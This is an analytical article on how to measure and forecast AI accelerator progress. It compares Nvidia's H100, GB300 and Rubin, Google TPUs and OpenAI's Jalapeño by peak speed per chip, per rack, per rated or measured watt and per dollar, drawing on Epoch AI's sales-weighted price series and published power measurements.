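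Specification sheets don't show how fast hardware will do actual work. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, a peak figure is often just the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed and the operations per cycle. Nvidia uses the boost clock for this, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before it exceeds its rated power and slows down. Epoch AI's study cites utilisation of 20% to 70% in AI training. That range spans a factor of 3.5, as much as the whole 8-bit gain from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, and a datasheet doesn't show where in it a chip will fall.

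Figures for products that don't exist yet are even less reliable. Lockwood's notes give an early specification of the Vera Rubin rack, with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That must be the figure for one package, since a whole GB300 NVL72 already has 576. By the time Tom's Hardware described the product in 2026, bandwidth per package had risen 69%, to 22 terabytes per second. Planned 8-bit speed changed much less, from 1,200 to 1,260 quadrillion operations per second. A forecaster who had used the early specification as a data point would have badly underestimated memory bandwidth, but would have been only slightly off on arithmetic speed.

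The rack series has all these weaknesses and very few points. A regression line fitted to the four 8-bit speeds, from the H100 server to the Vera Rubin NVL72, gives growth of 2.9 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.9. Over four years, speed would double at the low end of that interval and grow 2,300-fold at the high end. Starting from a rack of 32 H100s instead of one server lowers the central estimate to 2.0 times a year. The interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the four systems were independent draws around a steady trend. One company designed them all, and three share the same layout of 72 packages.

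The size of a rack is a design choice, a problem that more data would not fix. Nvidia went from 8 packages to 72 in one step and then stayed at 72 for three generations. The next increase will depend on how much power engineers can deliver to a cabinet, how they remove the heat, and how far they can run fast links. Lockwood reports that a single NVL72 already contains about 5,000 copper cables with a total length of two miles, and Peake gives the Rubin Ultra rack a power of 600 kilowatts. A line through past rack speeds leaves out these engineering limits, which a forecaster can study directly.

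There is still a reasonable case for following racks. Many buyers now order whole racks, and a rack's fast links let it serve large models in ways that 72 separate packages could not. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity is meant to measure this effect, which a count of packages misses. Rack designs are also public years ahead, so for the next two or three years a forecaster can use the manufacturer's plans instead of a fitted line, and multiply them by an estimate of how many racks will ship. While the number of packages per rack stays at 72, comparing racks gives the same ratios as comparing packages. The series is most useful as a list of known and planned products, with the four factors written out separately for each step so that the forecaster can decide which to extend.

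Epoch AI has moved away from speed per chip as its main hardware figure. In June 2024, its *Machine Learning Trends* listed "computational performance" among its main headings. The hardware entry in its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is performance per dollar, which buyers can compare across dies, packages and racks without first agreeing on what counts as a chip.

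## Power ratings and measured power

Watts, like dollars, work for any hardware, including H100 servers, GB300 racks and Google's TPUs. Dividing peak FLOP/s by power in watts gives a measure of energy efficiency in operations per joule, because a watt is one joule per second. The difficulty is choosing the power figure, which may cover the chip, the rack or the whole site, and may be a rating or a measurement.

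### One GB300 at three levels

Nvidia rates the GB300 at up to 1,400 watts. Its 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second work out to 3.57 trillion per watt. Nearly all the long series use this kind of power rating.

Lenovo rates its GB300 NVL72 rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and Gigabyte gives a maximum of 140 for its version. Dividing 135 kilowatts among 72 GPUs gives 1,875 watts each, but about a quarter of the rack's power, 34 kilowatts, goes to something other than GPUs. The 36 CPUs account for 11 kilowatts at 300 watts each. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) assumes, in the absence of a public figure, that each switch tray draws 1.7 kilowatts. If so, the nine trays would account for another 15. Network cards, drives, fans and electrical losses would make up the rest.

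To estimate a site's power from the power of its racks, Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the racks, such as the switches between them, then multiplies by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and power losses. The 1.4 is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio at full load of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI worked out both factors for data centres in general or for the GB200, so applying them to the GB300 is an approximation.

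| What the power figure covers | Watts per GB300 | Trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt | Share of chip-level figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, as rated | 1,400 | 3.57 | 100% |
| Rack | 1,875 | 2.67 | 75% |
| All computing equipment | 2,138 | 2.34 | 65% |
| Whole site | 2,993 | 1.67 | 47% |

Other estimates of the last row vary widely. SemiAnalysis uses 2,120 watts per GB300, counting the host CPU, network cards and a share of the cooling. *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* (Tom's Hardware) reports 2,550 watts of utility power, from OpenAI's comparison with its own chip. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of every chip by 2.5 to estimate total demand, which would give 3,500 watts. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run 472,000 GB300s at the lowest estimate and 286,000 at the highest.

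The multiplier of 2.5 is probably too high for the GB300. It comes from the GB200 NVL72, for which Epoch AI puts server power at 1.53 times GPU power. With GPUs rated at 1,200 watts, that implies a rack of about 132 kilowatts. The GB300 rack needs only slightly more power, although its GPUs are rated one-sixth higher, so its ratio is 1.34. The GB200 figure is also uncertain, since *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* assumes 120 kilowatts for the same rack.

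Analysts can also mistake the capacity of a rack's power shelves for the rack's power. Lenovo fits six 33-kilowatt shelves, or eight with spares, for a total of 198 or 264 kilowatts. Using those totals would overstate the rack's power by 47% or 96%, respectively.

The GB300 is 1.26 times as efficient as the H100 per watt of chip power, but 1.72 times as efficient per watt of server or rack power. Nvidia's standard server of eight H100s has a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts, according to Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* That is 1,275 watts per GPU, or 1.82 times the H100's 700-watt rating. Epoch AI uses the same factor to estimate the power of H100 clusters. Using server power instead of chip power lowers the H100's efficiency from 2.83 to 1.55 trillion operations per second per watt.

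How much of that extra gain is real depends on the power figures. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives a power budget of 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, which is 1,106 watts each and lowers the gain to 1.5. Also using Lenovo's 155-kilowatt peak for the GB300 lowers it to 1.3. The power figures also cover different parts of the cooling. An air-cooled server's power includes its fans, while a liquid-cooled rack needs fewer fans and relies on pumps whose power may be counted as part of the site's.

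### Epoch AI's trend and the newest chips

Two Epoch AI studies estimate how fast speed per rated watt has grown. The 2023 study, which used 32-bit arithmetic, found that the efficiency of 43 machine-learning accelerators doubled every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3), or 26% a year. For GPUs in general, it found a doubling every 2.7 years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found a doubling about every two years among the most efficient GPUs and TPUs.

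The number format probably explains part of the difference. The most efficient chip in the 2023 study was Nvidia's L40, at 0.30 trillion 32-bit operations per second per watt. The H100 reaches less than 0.1 trillion at 32 bits, so it appears less than a third as efficient as the L40 in that series. Rahman uses 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores for the leading chips, and in that format the H100 reaches 1.4 trillion per watt. Only Meta's MTIA accelerator was more efficient, at up to 2.1 trillion.

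Rahman wrote before Nvidia's Blackwell chips were on the market and thought they might be more efficient, depending on their power consumption. The next table extends the comparison to Blackwell and Rubin. The ratings up to the GB300 come from Nvidia's chip table. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives Rubin's rating as 900 to 1,150 watts per compute die, or 1,800 to 2,300 watts per package, depending on the power setting. "GB200" here means one GPU in a GB200 system.

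| | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power, watts | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 to 2,300 |
| 8-bit, trillion operations per second per watt | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 to 9.7 |
| 4-bit, trillion operations per second per watt | none | 8.3 | 10.7 | 15.2 to 19.4 |

From the H100 to the GB300, 8-bit speed per rated watt rose by a factor of 1.26 (1.25 with the rounded H100 speed in Nvidia's table), or 8% a year over three years. Growth of 40% a year would have given a factor of 2.7, and a doubling every three years would have given 2. Speed per die rose by the same factor of 1.26, because the GB300's two dies share 1,400 watts, which gives each die the same 700 watts as the H100's single die.

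At 8 bits, the GB300 is 14% less efficient than the GB200 because Nvidia raised the power limit by 200 watts but not the 8-bit speed. Blackwell also didn't raise the 16-bit efficiency record. At 16 bits, the GB200 reaches 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, matching the figure Rahman gave for the MTIA, and the GB300 reaches 1.8.

The gain is much larger when each chip uses its shortest number format, which is 4 bits for the GB300 and 8 bits for the H100. The GB300's speed per watt is then 3.8 times the H100's, an increase of 56% a year, well above the historical trend. Using TPP to adjust for the shorter numbers reduces the gain to 1.9 times, or 24% a year. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format often reduces accuracy by less than 1% compared with 8 bits, so much of the gain may be usable for inference. A buyer who has to stay at 8 bits gets a gain of 1.26 times.

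Rubin brings 8-bit efficiency back towards the old trend. It is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 four years earlier, and this growth of 28% to 36% a year falls between Epoch AI's two rates. The gain over the GB300 is similar at the rack level. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* puts a Vera Rubin NVL72 at 220 kilowatts, which makes it 2.1 times as efficient as a GB300 NVL72, though Nvidia has not published a power figure. A forecaster who had switched to 8% annual growth after seeing the GB300 would have expected 3.9 trillion operations per second per watt from its successor, about half of what Rubin provides even at its less efficient setting.

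Other companies' chips also suggest that the GB300's result does not reflect an industry-wide slowdown. According to the sales data in the first section, Google's TPU v6e already had 1.7 times the H100's speed per rated watt in 2024. The revised version of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip, will reach 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Shan and colleagues. At its rated 700 watts, that is 19.1 trillion per watt, 1.8 times the GB300's figure and close to the figure for Rubin at its lower power setting.

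### What accelerators draw at work

All these figures use rated power, also called thermal design power (TDP). According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, a chip can briefly draw more than its TDP, its average draw is usually lower, and designers allow for different safety margins. Epoch AI still considered TDP a reasonable approximation for machine learning because data-centre hardware runs all the time. However, laboratory measurements show that a chip can run all the time and still draw much less than its TDP.

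The broadest comparison is *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which ran a language model with 8 billion weights on accelerators from several companies and recorded power separately during prefill and decode. Prefill drew 75% to 100% of rated power on every platform, while decode and idle power varied much more.

| Accelerator | Idle, share of rated power | Decode, share of rated power |
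|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20% | 50% to 60% |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 80% |
| Gaudi, first generation | 30% | 45% to 60% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% |

Golden and colleagues summarise the idle results as 10% to 60% higher for Gaudi, SambaNova and Cerebras than for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs. These are evidently percentage points of rated power. Gaudi idles at 1.5 times the GPUs' share of rated power, SambaNova at twice and Cerebras at four times. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers measured the Cerebras and SambaNova systems at the rack's power distribution units and the GPUs with built-in sensors. Equipment around the chip would raise the Cerebras and SambaNova readings. Still, a CS-3 that idles at 80% of its rating has to be busy for much of the day to be efficient. Golden and colleagues calculate that it uses as little energy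 per token as a cluster of 32 H100s once it is busy 34% of the time.

Results for the H100 alone also differ between laboratories. *RPU* (2026) ran a model with 70 billion weights on four H100s, serving 32 requests at once, and measured 90% of rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. The decode figure is well below the 50% to 60% Golden and colleagues found, possibly because GPUs that share a model spend time waiting for one another. Power draw also depends on the number of simultaneous requests. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses measurements in which an H100 drew 300 watts with one request and 600 watts with 128. No such measurements had been published for Blackwell as of March 2026, so the paper assumed that the B200 would draw the same fractions of its rated power, with an uncertainty of 20%.

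Later measurements of Blackwell show that the fraction of rated power a GPU draws depends heavily on the workload. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested image models on the B200 and the newer B300. With ViT-Large, both GPUs drew all their rated power, and the B300 processed 11% more images per joule. With ConvNeXt-Base, the B300 drew only 36% of its rating and was 5.6 times slower than the B200. The low draw suggests that the GPU was idle between operations, though the test did not prove this. The results show that a newer chip with a higher rating doesn't always do more work per watt, but they are weak evidence about text generation.

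Where power is measured and how software handles repeated prompts can change a measured result as much as the hardware does. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared Nvidia's GB10, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, with the RTX PRO 6000, a separate graphics card. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card when the measurement covered only its GPU, but 1.03 times as much when it covered the whole package, including the memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) notes that serving software may store the results of a prompt and reuse them, so a test that sends the same prompt repeatedly can understate the energy for prefill by more than a factor of ten.

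### Estimates that start from rated power

Rated power works better for estimating the power connection a site needs than for estimating the energy it uses. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would require about 30 gigawatts if every chip ran at its full rating at the same time, so the figure is not an estimate of average consumption. Based on the *RPU* measurements, a fleet of H100s would draw 2.6 times as much power in prefill as in decode, but an estimate based on rated power would be the same for both.

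Replacing rated power with measured power corrects the per-watt figure only if measured work also replaces peak FLOP/s. At 34% of its rated power, an H100 draws 238 watts. Dividing its peak speed by 238 watts gives 8.3 trillion operations per second per watt, almost three times the figure based on rated power. But the chip draws so little power because most of its arithmetic circuits are idle, which means it isn't running at peak speed.

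Ratings can also favour one manufacturer over another. Golden and colleagues calculate that AMD's MI300 needs 0.81 times the H100's rated power for the same peak FLOP/s. But if the MI300 draws 80% of its rating during decode and the H100 draws 50% to 60%, the MI300 uses more power for the same peak FLOP/s. The MI300 also has about 20% more memory bandwidth per FLOP/s, so it may decode more tokens with that power. Only a measurement of tokens per joule would show which is more efficient.

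OpenAI's comparison of Jalapeño with Nvidia's systems has the same problem. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) divides throughput by rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300, although Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for a sustained period in the tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Jalapeño's lead is narrower when OpenAI uses all-in utility power, 1,180 watts against 2,550. The change in power figures can't be the reason, because it multiplies the GB300's power by 1.82 and Jalapeño's by only 1.69, so the lead would grow by 8% at the same throughput. Something else must differ between the two comparisons, perhaps the software settings.

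### Whether power is the scarce input

The main argument for forecasting in watts is that power limits how many chips a company can run. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space. A company can order more GPUs faster than it can get a larger grid connection, and cooling and backup generation also limit what an existing site can take. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes power as the factor that determines where companies build. If the grid connection is fixed, a chip with twice the speed per watt doubles the site's computing capacity, whatever the chip's price or size. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told an audience in 2026 that with a gigawatt of power "throughput per watt is revenue".

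OpenAI and Nvidia both have an interest in this argument. A comparison per chip would favour the GB300 over Jalapeño, which has half its rated power, and OpenAI prefers a comparison per unit of power. Huang used the argument to warn customers against choosing cheaper chips. Nvidia projects that the GB300 NVL72 will produce five times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, the H100's generation, but this also compares 4-bit arithmetic on the GB300 with 8-bit arithmetic on Hopper. The physical constraint exists whoever benefits from pointing it out, but that doesn't make the watt the right unit for every forecast.

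The opposing argument is that companies can get more power if they are willing to pay for it. They can install gas turbines and other generators on site, as xAI has done at its Colossus 2 data centre, where Shan and colleagues report that the grid connection lags far behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts the capital cost of a typical AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the building, land, labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion. Even if that $14 billion doubled, the total would rise by only 32%. A company that expects a good return on its chips could accept that increase to get them running sooner.

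The number of chips a fixed power supply can support also depends on the operator, who can set a power limit below the chips' rating. The computing centre in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* limits its H200s to 600 watts instead of 700. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes the same decision for about 83,000 GB200s. Lowering the limit from 1,200 to 960 watts per GPU cut the power budget for 36 GPUs from 56.2 to 49.6 kilowatts, so the site could hold 13% more GPUs. The operator calculated that total throughput would rise by about 11%, which means each GPU would lose about 2% of its speed.

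Speed per rated watt therefore depends partly on where the manufacturer sets the power limit. The last few hundred watts add little speed, so a company that wants the fastest package will publish a lower speed per watt than one that sets a lower limit on similar silicon. Rubin's two settings differ by 28% in power. This makes comparisons between single generations unreliable and may explain some of the GB300's poor result at 8 bits.

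PUE also differs between sites. The Uptime Institute assumes an average of 1.3 for AI data centres, against about 1.6 for data centres worldwide. For the same computing equipment, a site with a PUE of 1.6 would need 23% more power than one at 1.3. A forecaster who knows only the size of a grid connection has to guess the PUE and how much of the connection the operator keeps in reserve.

Most of these objections matter less over the next year or two, because a company can do little to enlarge the sites it is already building. A forecaster can treat planned power as fixed and divide it by the site-level watts per chip of the hardware on order to estimate how many chips will fit. Over five years or more, spending on generators and grid connections can change the power supply, so the forecast also has to include what companies will pay for another megawatt.

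## Chip prices and sales records

Companies buy AI hardware out of a budget, so they care about peak speed per dollar, whether it comes from one die or 144. Prices are harder to find than speeds. Most chips have no list price, large customers negotiate discounts, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. To measure growth in peak speed per dollar, a forecaster has to estimate what buyers paid and decide which purchases to count.

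### What the average dollar bought

The most detailed series comes from Epoch AI and covers sales in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It includes 24 chips: seven Nvidia GPUs, seven from AMD, six Google TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2, two Huawei chips and one from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

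Across all the chips, the first sum is the peak computing power sold in the quarter, measured in TPP to adjust for number format, and the second is what buyers paid for it. Dividing the first by the second gives the average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending. The table shows this average for two quarters, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1.

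| Chip | Performance per dollar, Q3 2024 | Share of spending, Q3 2024 | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 | Share of spending, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (for China) | 0.31 | 11% | – | – |
| H100 and H200 | 0.90 | 71% | 1.00 | 1% |
| GB200 | – | – | 1.76 | 26% |
| GB300 | – | – | 2.33 | 53% |
| Trainium2 | 4.23 | 1% | 4.38 | 2% |
| TPU v6e | 5.68 | 1% | 5.88 | 3% |
| Other | 1.70 | 17% | 2.42 | 15% |
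| Average | 1.03 | | 2.32 | |

A line fitted to the 12 quarterly averages of performance per dollar rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The central rate implies a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then the average roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell GPUs. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

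Individual chips hardly became better value over this period. The GB200 rose from 1.72 in its first quarter to 1.76 a year later, entirely because of inflation, since Epoch AI keeps the chip's price fixed and states spending in 2025 dollars. The average rose because Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero to 79% in five quarters.

By the end of 2025, that shift could add little more growth. The average was 2.32, almost the same as the GB300's 2.33, so it would barely have risen even if every buyer had chosen the GB300. Further growth requires better chips, lower prices or more spending on the cheaper Google and Amazon designs. Rubin's TPP is 2.3 times the GB300's, according to Nvidia's training figures. If all buyers moved from the GB300 to Rubin within a year, 49% annual growth would require Rubin to cost no more than about $66,000, compared with about $42,000 for the GB300. If the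 move took two years, the limit would be about $44,000.

Epoch AI calculated the 36% to 66% interval by resampling the data. But the data cover 12 quarters and include only one changeover between major generations, so they provide very little evidence about how often changeovers happen or how large the next one will be.

### Why fits in the same unit disagree

Most earlier studies of speed per dollar found slower growth. In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets to cover 470 AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, and found that speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years. It considered doubling times below two years or above three implausible, which would rule out the new central estimate of 1.7 years.

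| What the fit covers | How it counts chips | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | each model once | 33% |
| 26 of them common in machine learning | each model once | 40% |
| 57 of them, best value in each month | best model only | 26% |
| Leading data-centre GPUs, server prices | each model once | about 30% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | fastest model of each year | 37% |
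| 24 chips, 2023–2025, TPP | by spending | 49% |

The fourth row comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). The fifth is calculated from two trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of the fastest GPUs grew 69% a year while their release prices grew 23%, and dividing 1.69 by 1.23 gives 37% annual growth in speed per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard also showed 37% in spring 2026, then 49% in November. The new series includes no sales after 2025, so the increase came from the change of method.

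Weighting has a large effect on the trend, even with the same chips and prices. The best-value chip in Epoch AI's data was the TPU v6e, which first appears in the third quarter of 2024. No other chip in the data had beaten it by the end of 2025, so a series that tracked only the best value would have been flat for those five quarters, apart from inflation. The spending-weighted average more than doubled over the same period. An unweighted fit would also give Trainium2 as much influence in early 2024 as the H100, although buyers spent $60 million on Trainium2 and $16 billion on the H100.

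The measured growth rate also depends on which GPUs are sampled. The 2022 study found faster growth among GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, but tentatively attributed this to laboratories starting to buy better GPUs. It therefore treated the rate for all 470 GPUs as the better measure of hardware progress. The 2026 series deliberately includes such changes in what people buy, so it is better for turning a forecast of chip spending into a forecast of capacity, while an unweighted series better shows how fast designers improve their products. In its 2023 hardware study, for example, Epoch AI found the most computation per dollar in AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card.

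A three-year period can give very different growth rates depending on the method. Dividing the last quarter of the 2026 series by the first gives 40% a year, while the fitted line gives 49%, because the line gives weight to the flat stretch before the steep rise. Adjusting for inflation matters less, raising the fitted rate from 45% to 49%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that no price index exists for AI goods specifically, and uses general consumer prices, as Epoch AI's new series does. Epoch AI's 2024 series used a producer price index for the data industry.

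The dollar and the watt also give different long-run trends. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit speed of the fastest GPUs grew 55% a year per rated watt but 37% a year per dollar, because prices rose faster than power. If that gap continues, a forecast that assumes chips' power demand will grow as fast as spending on them will be too high. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 6% a year, so any of the rates in the table could be far too high for text generation, which usually depends on bandwidth.

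### How much depends on 4-bit speed

The GB300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed instead of the usual double, so its TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits.

Epoch AI evidently used the 4-bit figure to calculate its value of 2.33 for the GB300. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and costs $26,000. To offer 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, the GB300 would have to cost about $42,300 using its 4-bit figure, or $28,200 using its 8-bit one. Only the first price falls within the range of $38,000 to $49,000 given in Epoch AI's notes on chip sales. Epoch AI also gives the GB300 roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, and Nvidia's ratings produce a factor of 197 at 4 bits but only 132 at 8.

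| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the series (Blackwell prices worked out from the ratios) | $26,000 | $37,300 | $42,300 |
| Performance per dollar, highest TPP | 1 | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Performance per dollar, 8-bit speed | 1 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

At 8 bits, the GB300 offers 1.55 times as much speed per dollar as the H100. It offers 12% less than the GB200 because it costs more and has the same 8-bit speed. A buyer who runs models at 8 bits might still prefer the GB300 for its larger memory. Its memory bandwidth per dollar is 1.47 times the H100's, close to the gain in 8-bit speed per dollar.

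The number format also affects the growth rate of the whole series. If the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed and every other chip is unchanged, the quarterly data give growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. The average for the end of 2025 falls from 2.32 to 1.91, with no growth between the third and fourth quarters. The 49% rate suits forecasts of capacity for work that can use 4-bit arithmetic, such as much of inference, while 40% is the better estimate from these data for work that needs at least 8 bits.

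Figures that use plain operations per second are even more sensitive to number format. Epoch AI's introduction to AI chips gives launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100, and says the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar. That ratio is consistent with comparing the H100's 8-bit speed to the P100's 16-bit speed. In TPP, the gain would be about ninefold.

### How good the prices are

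The H100 has the best price evidence of the recent chips, but the reports disagree. According to sources that Epoch AI collected, Jensen Huang of Nvidia put total sales of the H100 and H200 outside China at 4 million GPUs for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's own breakdown of Nvidia's revenue suggests about $126 billion, or around $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis reported prices of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after recent cuts. Epoch AI settled on a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

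The GB300's range is less direct, because Epoch AI derived it by adding 10% to 20% to its GB200 range. Depending on which ends of the H100 and GB300 ranges are compared, the gain is 1.7 to 3.0 times in TPP, or 1.1 to 2.0 times at 8 bits. That uncertainty is as large as the effect of the number format.

Huang also reported sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but he counted each die as a GPU, so the total was 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million. If the gap exists only because the model's prices are too high, Blackwell's performance per dollar should be 18% higher than the series shows. Epoch AI lists other possible reasons, including errors in how it divides revenue between generations.

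Price errors affect the weights in the average less. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue, allocates it to chips and divides by price to get units. Multiplying those units by the same price gives the allocated revenue again. An error in the GB300's price therefore changes its performance per dollar but barely changes its share of spending.

Epoch AI's chip prices are hard to compare between companies because each chip is priced at its cost to the company that owns it. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, while Google pays the chip company Broadcom to produce its TPUs and pays no margin to a separate designer. Amazon gets its Trainium2 chips in a similar way, for about $4,000 each. The TPU price also leaves out the cost of Google's own design staff.

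Most of the TPU v6e's apparent lead over Nvidia's GB200 in performance per dollar comes from the difference in margins. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Google pays about $4,100 for it. It estimates that a B200, the GPU in the GB200, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia charges nearly six times that. The TPU offers 3.3 times as much peak performance as the GB200 per dollar of purchase price, but only about 1.3 times as much per dollar of production cost.

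So far this has affected the level of the series more than its growth. Nvidia's separately listed chips alone give growth of 48% a year, almost the same as all 24 chips together. That could change if spending moves towards custom chips. Moving a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e at the end of 2025 would have raised the average by 15% without any change in either chip. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the share of custom chips may already be rising. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, who will presumably pay more than Google does.

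Margins also change with demand. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75%, so it charges four times what a chip costs to make. At the 60% that Epoch AI estimates for Broadcom, Nvidia would charge 2.5 times the production cost, and every Nvidia chip would deliver 60% more performance per dollar. That is more than a year of growth at the fitted rate, with no improvement in the hardware. A shortage would lower performance per dollar. Cambricon's average price for its Siyuan 590 rose 26% in 2025, the year the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 to China and Cambricon gained several large new customers.

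The series captures few of these movements. Only the H100 and H200 prices change over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Every other chip has a fixed price, so later discounts on the GB200 would not appear. Export rules can also change average performance per dollar by changing the mix of chips sold. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and made up 11% of spending in early 2025. Excluding it would have raised that quarter's average by 9%, so the ban on H20 exports looks like an improvement in hardware.

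### From the module to the whole site

The prices in Epoch AI's series are for the accelerator module alone, without the CPUs, power supplies, switches and network. An eight-GPU H100 server, including network equipment, costs 38% more than its GPUs, according to one component-cost estimate. Rahman's 2024 series instead uses one-eighth of the price of Nvidia's own eight-GPU server. For the A100, that gives $25,000 at launch, while buyers in 2023 paid about $10,000 for the GPU by itself.

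Prices for complete H100 servers and GB300 racks vary with the buyer. In Epoch AI's small sample of public listings, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU. Large cloud companies paid much less, about $23,700 per GPU, according to SemiAnalysis. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, or around $53,500 per GPU. SemiAnalysis puts the large cloud companies' price for a GB200 rack at $3.2 million. HSBC's estimates imply that a GB300 rack costs 15% more, which would bring their price to $51,300 per GPU.

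| Prices compared | H100, per GPU | GB300, per GPU | Gain per dollar, 8-bit | Gain per dollar, highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | $26,000 | $42,300 | 1.55 | 2.33 |
| Whole systems, smaller buyers | $35,000 | $53,500 | 1.65 | 2.48 |
| Whole systems, large cloud companies | $23,700 | $51,300 | 1.17 | 1.75 |

Counting the whole system slightly raises the gain for a smaller buyer and sharply lowers it for a large one. The third row is rough because it combines three separate estimates, and the H100 price comes from late in the product's life, after Nvidia had cut it. The rack price also includes switches that connect 72 GPUs with fast links, while a buyer of nine H100 servers would pay extra for a slower network between them. Still, large buyers account for much of the market, and module prices may overstate their gain.

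Total cost of ownership adds the building, power equipment, electricity and upkeep. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Five years of running costs would total $4.5 billion, so electricity has little effect on the comparison. Servers make up 60% of the total cost, and most of the rest depends on how much power the site needs.

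Total cost of ownership mostly adds speed per watt to the dollar measure, so a rough calculation for the GB300 can combine the gain per dollar of server price with the gain per watt. Suppose a GB300 site costs 100 units, with 60 for servers and 40 for everything else, and that the 40 rises in proportion to power. To get the same 8-bit speed from H100 servers, a smaller buyer would spend 60 × 1.65 on servers and 40 × 1.72 on everything else, since the GB300 rack delivers up to 1.72 times as much speed per watt. The total is 168, so the GB300 gives 1.68 times as much speed per dollar of total cost. For a large cloud company, the factor is 1.39. If the true gain per watt is 1.3, the lowest of the estimates from power budgets, both factors fall by about 0.17.

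### The price of a capability

The price of a given benchmark score falls much faster than the price of peak FLOP/s, because developers also improve models and the software that runs them. The figures above therefore don't measure how fast AI gets cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If FLOP/s per dollar grows 49% a year, hardware alone would take over six years to cut costs 13-fold.

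Prices in individual examples can fall faster than the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached that score at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it at 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

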